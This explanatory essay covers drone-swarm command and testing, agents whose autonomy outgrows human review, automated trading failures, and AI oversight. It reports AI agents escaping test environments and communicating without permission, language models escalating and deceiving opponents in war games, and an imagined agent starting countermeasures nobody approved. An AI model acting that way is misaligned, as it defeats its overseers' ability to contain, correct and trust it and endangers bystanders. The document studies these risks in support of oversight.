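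When a swarm loses a few drones, its commander's workload may not drop at once to the level normal for the smaller swarm. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participants had to name its colour. When the swarm shrank by two drones from one clip to the next, people tended to report a higher workload than if it had stayed the same size, although several described relief when the number fell. When the swarm grew by eight, they became less accurate. The participants were members of the public, and software can easily report a missing drone, so the study provides little evidence of how many drones a trained commander can handle.

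### What armed forces have fielded

The best-documented combat use is in Ukraine, on a much smaller scale than the demonstrations. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the local company Swarmer more than 100 times. A typical mission had three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs, and the largest had eight. A person chose the target and authorised the attack, while the drones coordinated the timing and order of the strikes among themselves. Three people could run a mission that would otherwise have needed nine. This saving is smaller than OFFSET's, but the Ukrainian units achieved it under enemy jamming and fire.

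China has shown much larger groups, but only in tests. A state-owned electronics company flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017. In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a military trial in which it said one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. Outsiders can't tell from such footage how autonomous the drones were, how many people were off camera, or whether anyone tried to jam them.

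The American effort has changed hands several times. In August 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years to keep pace with China. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, cited experts who expected swarms to push people into supervisory roles. Robertson (2025) reported in *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* that the programme's future was in doubt by the change of administration in January 2025. News reports that summer put its deliveries in the hundreds. Replicator bought its drones and the software to coordinate them under separate contracts, so the drones it delivered did not necessarily operate as a swarm.

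The Pentagon then handed the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of its Special Operations Command. In January 2026 the department's AI strategy added Swarm Forge, a project in which elite military units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group also helped launch a $100 million competition for software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for many vehicles. In November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) that the Pentagon was developing software to let one operator control a mixed group of uncrewed systems. All of this is development work, and the Pentagon has published no detailed account of one of its operators commanding a swarm in combat.

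On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a temporary team called Project Agincourt will prepare for the command. Owen West, a former Marine who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead the team. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

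West and Strasiser set the timetable in a one-page memo on 30 November, which Vincent obtained. They want the command to reach "initial operational capability" by 1 October 2027. The term means that a new organisation can begin work, usually with only part of its staff and equipment. It doesn't mean that any particular swarm will be ready. The Pentagon was to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of the month, and choose a commander by 7 January. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

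The memo's mission statement is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on stopping a drone than the drone cost. It doesn't mention testing or supervision, but the Pentagon's rules on reviewing autonomous weapons still apply. The command will be well placed to set common standards for recalling drones and handling lost links, and it would be much cheaper to do so before the services buy systems that can't work together.

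### Why testing each drone does not test the swarm

A drone that passes every test alone can still fail in a group. Suppose a drone can fly for 15 minutes and heads home when it has five minutes of power left, which is ample when it flies alone. If 100 of these drones take off together and the landing site can receive only ten a minute, about half will run out of power in the air, even if the flight home takes no time.

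Brown (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, studied congestion at launch. OFFSET aimed to launch 250 vehicles from a small area, where errors in satellite positioning made it hard to keep them apart and vehicles blocked one another. Brown adjusted the launch in simulation before the final field exercise, then recorded how often and for how long vehicles got stuck during the exercise. Afterwards, Brown used the mission plan to check whether the simulation predicted congestion reliably. This is good practice, but a simulation that predicts congestion correctly may still be wrong about electronic jamming or enemy fire.

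Losses and broken links also change how a group behaves. A swarm might lose any of ten members without trouble, but split in two if it loses the eleventh, the only relay between its halves. An enemy will look for that relay, and may also use decoys to draw the whole group to one place or send false position reports that make drones swerve when there is no risk of collision.

Testers can combine trials of single vehicles, simulation, flights that mix real and simulated drones, and full field exercises, but all four methods have gaps. Northrop Grumman's detailed simulation could handle only about ten vehicles on one computer, even with most of the physics left out. To simulate more than 100, the team used a simpler program that didn't run the robots' own software and roughly estimated what they would detect and how many would be lost. It was useful for checking whether a plan covered the town,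 but it couldn't have revealed a fault in the drones' software. More computing power would help, but testers would still have to guess what the enemy will do.

Field exercises are realistic but scarce. Five swarm sizes, four rates of loss, four levels of jamming and four enemy tactics make 320 combinations, and flying each one 30 times would take 9,600 flights. The Raytheon BBN team completed 20 shifts in the final exercise. Even 20 identical missions without a failure would show only that the failure rate was probably below 14%, and these shifts differed in size, weather and plan. Testers should use simulation to find the conditions in which the swarm is close to failing, such as the number of drones that just fills the landing site, and use their few real flights to test those conditions.

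The software also changes quickly. During the exercise, Northrop Grumman's team decided that drones with low batteries should land near a collection point. It wrote the new tactic, checked it in simulation within two hours and used it the same day with more than 70 drones. That pace was reasonable for unarmed drones with safety staff on the ground. Hegseth wants the new command to adapt at a similar pace, but an armed swarm would need a standard set of simulated missions, including some with losses and jamming, that testers can run overnight after every change.

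### What still works when the link fails

Some controls on a governed swarm depend on the radio link to the commander, and others on the links between the drones.

| Condition | If the drones lose the commander | If they also lose one another |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Works, because each drone has a clock | Works |
| Area limit | Works while the drones know where they are | Works on the same terms |
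| Permitted types of target | Works as well as the image recognition does, but nobody can correct it | The same, without a second drone to compare pictures |
| Limit on the total number of attacks | Works if the drones share a count | Fails, unless each drone has its own share |
| Approval before an attack | Fails, so the drones have to hold fire | Fails |
| Recall | Fails | Fails |
| Records | Stay on board until the drone returns | Disappear with any drone that doesn't return |
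| A named commander who answers for the mission | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The area limit can fail because an enemy that jams radios will often interfere with satellite navigation too. False satellite signals could make a drone calculate that it is over the wood when it is over the village. A drone that also compares the ground below with stored images is less likely to make this error.

The swarm can exceed its limit on attacks when drones lose contact with one another. If the 12 drones are allowed to attack three launchers in all and the group splits into two halves that can't communicate, each half could make three attacks, for a total of six. If all 12 lose contact with one another, the total could reach 36, provided they carry enough weapons. Dividing the limit before launch prevents this, for example by allowing three particular drones one attack each. The swarm then stays within its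 limit even if radio contact fails, but it can't attack if the enemy shoots down those three.

A commander can't recall drones without a communications link, but giving them a permission to attack that expires can have much of the same effect. The drones might be allowed to attack only if they have received a signal to continue within the last two minutes. If the signal stops, the permission lapses without the commander having to contact them. However, a jammer can also disarm the swarm by blocking the signal for two minutes. A longer period makes the swarm harder to disarm but leaves more time for a mistake that nobody can stop, so the commander should set the period for each mission according to who else is in the area.

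Northrop Grumman's swarm relied on one central program to turn the operator's orders into instructions for the vehicles, so if that program failed, nobody could command the swarm. The team planned to run copies on the vehicles themselves. This would remove the single point of failure, but an order to stop would then have to reach every copy. Testers can check this by cutting the link mid-exercise and recording how many drones stop attacking, how long the last one takes to stop, and where each one ends up.

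## What happens when autonomy grows faster than supervision

An organisation can fall behind in supervising its agents for months without noticing, because weaker checks find fewer mistakes and the agents' record appears to improve. Individual supervisors usually know when they are behind because their queue gets longer.

### How thin review makes agents look reliable

Suppose a company has one reviewer, who spends 40 hours a week checking its agents' actions. The agents get 2% of their actions wrong, and this rate never changes. The company doubles the agents' activity every quarter but doesn't hire a second reviewer.

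| Quarter | Actions a week | Review time for each | Errors made | Share caught | Errors caught | Recorded error rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.4 minutes | 20 | 80% | 16 | 1.6% | 4 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1.2 minutes | 40 | 50% | 20 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 36 seconds | 80 | 20% | 16 | 0.4% | 64 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 18 seconds | 160 | 5% | 8 | 0.1% | 152 |

The shares of errors caught are invented, and a real reviewer's share might fall more slowly. By the fourth quarter the agents seem 16 times as reliable as in the first, while uncaught errors have risen from 4 a week to 152. A manager who sees only the recorded error rate has a good reason to let the agents do more without approval. The agents then do more work, each review gets shorter again, and the recorded error rate falls further.

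In the earlier cost model, the recorded rate is *p* × *d*, the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch. It falls when the agents get better and when the reviewing gets worse. To tell these apart, the company has to measure *d* separately, for example with planted errors. If the reviewer finds 5 of 100 planted errors in the fourth quarter, the true rate is about 0.1% ÷ 0.05, or 2%, and the agents haven't improved.

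Another way to estimate the total number of errors is to have a second reviewer check the same work independently. Suppose the first reviewer catches 16 errors in a week and the second catches 10, including 8 of the same ones. The first reviewer found 80% of the second reviewer's errors, so those 16 are probably about 80% of the total, which would be 20. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

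Most companies could also get some warning that supervision is falling behind from records they already keep. Falling review times and rejection rates are one sign. If customers are the first to find a growing share of the errors, the internal checks are probably failing. Companies should also record how long each error went undetected and what evidence supported each increase in the agents' authority.

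### Evidence that a clean record can mislead

NASA made a related mistake with the space shuttle. After several flights, engineers found that hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets. Each shuttle had come back safely, so managers gradually accepted the damage as normal. In January 1986, a seal failed on the shuttle Challenger and all seven people aboard died. NASA misjudged damage it knew about, but a company that reviews little of its agents' work may never learn of their errors.

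Careful evaluators of AI also count periods without major incidents as evidence of safety. In a March 2026 review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, METR (2026) gave some weight to the weeks of public use that had passed without one. This is reasonable, since a very dangerous model would probably have caused visible trouble among so many users, but it is much weaker evidence against harm that nobody has looked for.

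Since then, several organisations have found that AI agents left the test environments meant to contain them. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test records for such cases. In August, the company discovered that it had overlooked some records, as it explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Those records contained a January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's statement about public use was still correct, because the incident happened in a test, but nobody could have counted the incident in March because it had not yet been found. A later search of 481 million records found no other case as serious.

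OpenAI discovered its problem faster, but it had an earlier warning. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) reports that signs of OpenAI's agents communicating without permission were visible inside the company from May, but staff understood them only after a security alert in July.

Armed forces may learn even less from a record with few reported mistakes, because an attack counts as a mistake only after somebody investigates it. Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, so it will probably find fewer mistakes even if the command makes as many as before.

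This evidence supports separate steps in the sequence, but it doesn't establish how often one organisation goes through all of them. Some companies that reduce their checks will be right to do so because their agents really have improved.

### Why organisations accept the gap

Companies don't bear all the harm their agents cause. Suppose thorough review costs a company $2 million a year and prevents $5 million of expected harm, $4 million of which would fall on customers and bystanders. Dropping the review saves the company a net $1 million and leaves customers and bystanders with the $4 million in expected harm. Lawsuits and fines can change this calculation, but only if the victims can trace the harm to the agent.

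The benefits of autonomy also arrive sooner than the harms. A manager who removes an approval step can report the savings next month. If the change creates a 5% chance of a serious accident each year, a manager who moves on after three years has an 86% chance (0.95<sup>3</sup>) of never seeing one. The next manager then takes over a process that seems cheap and safe.

Rivalry adds to the pressure, even on companies that want to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. The critic Nathan Calvin pointed out that Anthropic had also dropped its promise to slow or stop development unilaterally if it couldn't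 show that the risks were acceptable.

In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic needed flexibility and could raise the industry's standards more effectively as a leading company. He cited stronger state laws and costly safeguards against biological weapons as results. The argument may well be right, but every leading company can make it, and if they all do, none of them slows down. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic has made real sacrifices but is still doing less than the danger requires.

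### The case for moving fast

Supporters of faster military adoption start with what an opponent could do with agents. *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer, 2025) argues that the first country to use agents well gains an advantage that is "overwhelmingly decisive at every level of warfare." Western headquarters take 24 to 72 hours to complete a decision cycle, and the paper predicts that an enemy with agents will act several times in that period. It also argues that armed forces can learn what agents are good for only by using them in realistic exercises, so waiting for complete evidence would prevent anyone from collecting it.

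Two of the three authors are executives at Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, and they disclose a commercial interest in the outcome. The third, Benjamin Jensen, is an academic. The executives' interest is a reason to discount the paper's confident forecasts, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Some defences have to act faster than people can. A missile that flies one kilometre a second and appears over the horizon 30 kilometres away will arrive in 30 seconds. A defender against automated cyberattacks may have a similar problem, since an attacker's software can move through a network while an analyst is still reading the first alert.

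Supporters can also point to deaths caused by human decisions. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Software that acted on its own data might not have fired.

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, reflects a similar view of delay, blaming earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that kept good technology from the armed forces. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that national security staff have often had weaker AI models than the public, partly because of slow purchasing and the rules on classified networks. A year-long review can leave an analyst using a worse tool for that year.

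According to the journal, the memorandum drops earlier requirements for several layers of pre-deployment review and assumes that work on speed and safety can proceed in parallel. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz. Nguyen defends the memorandum's approach because he thinks the government can demand both speed and assurance if it tests systems before deployment, monitors them in use and can cut off any that go wrong. Horowitz sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits, but doubts that people will trust this administration to carry out the parts about responsible use.

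### Where speed helps and where it doesn't

The argument for acting without human approval is strongest for missile defence, where a missile can arrive in 30 seconds and waiting for a person means losing the ship. It is weaker when other steps take longer than the decision. If an aircraft needs two hours to arm and reach its target, cutting the decision from ten minutes to ten seconds shortens the whole attack by less than 8%, so a ten-minute check of the target adds little delay.

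A faster system isn't necessarily reliable. Suppose one headquarters chooses ten targets a day and gets 5% of them wrong, while another uses agents to choose 100 and gets 10% wrong. The second hits 90 correct targets a day instead of 9.5, but makes 10 mistakes a day instead of one every two days. Commanders who count only the targets destroyed will see a great success, but whether it is one depends on what the mistakes hit, a consideration missing from the argument for speed.

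In the imaginary scene that opens Jensen and colleagues' article, a logistics agent notices that the prices of iron, copper and coal resemble those before Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in 1904. An intelligence agent finds the evidence inconclusive. Within about three minutes, a planning agent nevertheless alerts human planners and prompts other agents to begin national countermeasures, including "digital smokescreens". Nobody in the scene approves the smokescreens, although Jensen and colleagues promise human oversight elsewhere in the article.

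Such an agent could raise far more false alarms than real ones because attacks are rare, although the paper presents the example as a success. If the agent checked the markets every day and gave a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days, it would give between three and four false alarms a year. If a real attack came once in 25 years, there would be about 91 false alarms for each real one, even if the agent never missed an attack. An opponent who saw America's smokescreens go up 91 times might reasonably suspect that America was preparing to attack.

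In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) goes much further and predicts that any military that keeps people in or on the loop after 2030 will lose. The prediction depends on AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people, which Lacey expects by 2035 at the latest. Lacey also assumes that the systems will stay aligned with their commanders' aims. If both assumptions hold, a human veto might only add delay. If the systems don't stay aligned, the faster force could lose control of its own weapons first. The forecast is a good reason to work urgently on alignment, but not to remove people from today's less reliable systems.

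### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Financial firms handed fast decisions to software long before armies did, and some of their failures are well documented. On 1 August 2012 a faulty update at Knight Capital, then one of America's largest share traders, lost the firm more than $460 million.

A technician had installed new code on only seven of Knight's eight servers. On the eighth, customer orders triggered an old function that Knight no longer used but had never removed. A 2005 code change had broken the part that checked whether an order was complete, so the function kept sending more. In the first 45 minutes of trading, it sent over four million orders while processing 212 customer orders, according to the US market regulator, the SEC (2013). Knight lost about $10 million a minute during that time.

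Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails had not been designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the legal case, describes how Knight kept sending orders while its technicians looked for the fault. The technicians made the problem worse in one attempted repair by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to malfunction like the eighth.

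Knight had software that tracked its total financial exposure but couldn't stop the orders. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, according to the regulator's order as reported by Courthouse News. If these positions grew steadily, an automatic limit of $500 million on their combined value would have halted trading after about three and a half minutes.

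A 2010 rule already required firms like Knight to assess their controls. The SEC found that Knight had mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. Knight had also drawn overly narrow lessons from earlier incidents. A company reviewing its agents in the same way could confirm that they have an approval step and a log, yet never discover that it has no quick way to stop them.

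### The flash crash of 2010

Much of the damage in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 came from programs that, unlike Knight's, were doing what their owners wanted. At 2:32 p.m., with markets already nervous about European debt, an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, according to the official report quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010).

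The firm's program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. It ignored price and time and finished within 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The same firm had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mix of people and programs that considered price and time.

Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. A simplified model shows when this feedback gets out of hand. Let *V* be the volume in one minute and *B* the ordinary trading that has nothing to do with the program. If each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times in the next minute, counting the first sale, then:

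next minute's volume = *B* + 0.09*kV*

If *k* is 5, the volume settles at about 1.8 times *B*. If *k* is 12, then 0.09*k* is 1.08, and the volume grows by more than 8% every minute until something interrupts it. The threshold is a *k* of about 11. A program that is harmless on a calm day can therefore be dangerous on a volatile one, and its owner wouldn't discover this by testing it in isolation.

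In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. At one point the Dow Jones share index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), one of the regulators, said the disruption spread to other markets within minutes, as traders who profit from price differences moved between them. Some shares briefly sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

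At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The price stopped falling and soon began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The one large sale's contribution to the crash is disputed. The exchange objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and that the orders were a normal way to reduce risk. Prosecutors later won a conviction against a British trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed fake orders on the same market that day. Chilton, too, thought there was no single culprit. That makes the case more relevant to agents from different owners, because correcting any one participant might not have prevented the crash.

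Opposing military agents could form a similar loop. Suppose one country's agent moves ships when it detects preparations for war, and another country's agent counts moving ships as preparation. Each would follow its own rules correctly, and its response would reinforce the other's assessment. An exchange can pause all trading and cancel bad trades afterwards, but nobody can pause two countries' forces in a crisis or undo what they have done.

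### Language models in war games

Researchers have used simulated crises to see how language models might behave in such a loop. In the best-known early study, from January 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model each lead an invented country for 14 turns. On each turn, the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Rivera and colleagues tested five models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. They also tended to build up their arms, though they rarely launched nuclear attacks.

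Those models are long out of date, and the study didn't compare them with people. Later in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' on strategy but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive.

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw. The models reasoned in detail about their opponents' intentions and sometimes deceived them, so more capable models were not necessarily more peaceful.

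Payne found that GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This is Payne's most useful result for the debate about speed. Someone who tested the model only in open-ended games would have misjudged how it behaves under pressure.

None of these experiments can measure how likely an AI adviser would be to start a war. Twenty-one games among three models are a small sample, and the results depend on the actions and rewards the researchers wrote into the rules. A model may also detect that the scenario is a game and treat it as one, perhaps imitating the fiction and strategy books in its training data. People take risks in games that they wouldn't take in real life, so a high rate of nuclear use would be hard to interpret even with human players.

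Real leaders have time to telephone an opponent, consult allies or do nothing, and they know that their own families could die. They also face things the games leave out, such as false reports, exhausted staff and rivals at home who call restraint weakness. The simulations could therefore overstate or understate the danger. They are better suited to comparing models, or the same model with and without a deadline, before anyone lets a model advise a headquarters.

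### Who has the capacity to check

In 2025 the Pentagon ordered its testing office's staff cut to 46 people, about half the previous number, and it later proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. Yet the Senate committee's draft rules would give the office more to do, including making sure that autonomous weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", the Arms Control Association reports.

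If the budget fell to a third while the number of systems doubled, the office could spend a sixth as much on each. The armed services also run tests, and automation may make some testing cheaper. NSPM-11 ordered agencies to develop common testing methods within 120 days and to plan a test range for AI. But Nguyen, who supports the memorandum, warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and wants Congress to pay for independent evaluation. Cutting the test office would weaken the testing that the policy's supporters rely on to make moving quickly safe.

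Checks on the companies developing the models are also thin. In February, Anthropic's models were passing most of its tests for dangerous autonomy, so the tests could no longer show whether a model was below the danger level. The company based its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers a later report from the company. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low as of July, in their view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the risk will rise as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

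The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. To its credit, Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have allowed a harsher review to be published.

METR had much greater access for two assessments it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again judged that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it might help competitors. METR could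 still state its conclusions, but readers can't check most of the reasons for them.

Amodei has proposed going further by placing outside evaluators inside each company, where they would see what employees see, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Bank supervisors differ on the last point, because a bank can't dismiss them. An evaluator without legal powers can still find and publish a problem, which is more than most companies allow now, but it can't make the company act.

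A broader system of audits is due to begin soon. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the result as self-regulation.

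By 31 December each company has to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later, when each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet the December requirement for an auditor by signing a contract, before any auditing is done.

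The audits will be more useful if the auditors can choose their own tests and publish their findings. An auditor who merely confirms that the listed controls exist would repeat Knight's mistake. Even a good audit of a developer won't reveal whether a customer has given an agent too much authority or cut reviewers, so companies and armed forces that use agents need checks of their own.

### Keeping growth and supervision together

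The most direct remedy is to let the agents' activity grow only as fast as people and tools can review it. Suppose three reviewers can each check 30 actions an hour and should be busy no more than 70% of the time. Together they can review 63 actions an hour. If 5% of the agents' actions need human review, the agents may take at most 1,260 actions an hour. To double that, the company has to double its reviewing capacity or show that only 2.5% of actions need review.

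Managers under pressure will be tempted to relabel risky actions as safe, so someone who doesn't benefit from the extra output should decide which actions need review. The company should treat a falling error rate as grounds for giving an agent more authority only if it has also shown that reviewers were still catching as many planted errors over the same period. Otherwise, the rate may fall because reviewers are missing errors, and the agent would get more autonomy as a result. This rule costs little compared with hiring more people.

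Pacing is hard for one company to sustain if its competitors don't do the same, as Anthropic's dropped promise suggests. Customers could write review limits into their contracts, and regulators could require such limits where the harm falls on third parties. In war, observing a limit that the enemy ignores might be dangerous. Missile defence needs an exception. Nobody will have time to review its decisions in use, so testing it before deployment is more important.

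The delays described earlier for payments and strikes slow operations much less if they apply only to irreversible actions. They are especially useful when two automated systems may be reacting to each other, because they give the feedback loop time to die down. The flash crash, for example, stopped after a five-second pause.

A company that follows the earlier advice to have clerks process some invoices by hand still has to decide how many clerks to keep. If agents process 600 invoices a day and the remaining clerks can manage 60, one day without the agents leaves 540 unprocessed, which is nine days' work for the clerks. Keeping enough clerks for all 600 would cancel most of the savings. It is better to keep enough for the invoices that can't wait and to practise with the agents switched off a few times a year. A military staff can do the equivalent by planning a small operation without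 the software, using people who have done it before.

Incident reports work more slowly, because someone has to make a mistake first, but they can help organisations that haven't made it yet. The reports should include near misses, such as a wrong payment that a clerk cancelled. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report such events confidentially to a NASA system, with some protection from penalties. A company that starts a similar system will probably see its number of recorded errors rise, and a manager whose bonus depends on that number will discourage reports. Someone with the authority to stop the agents also has to read the reports. Knight's software sent 97 warnings, and if an employee with that authority had read them before the market opened, it might have saved the firm $460 million.
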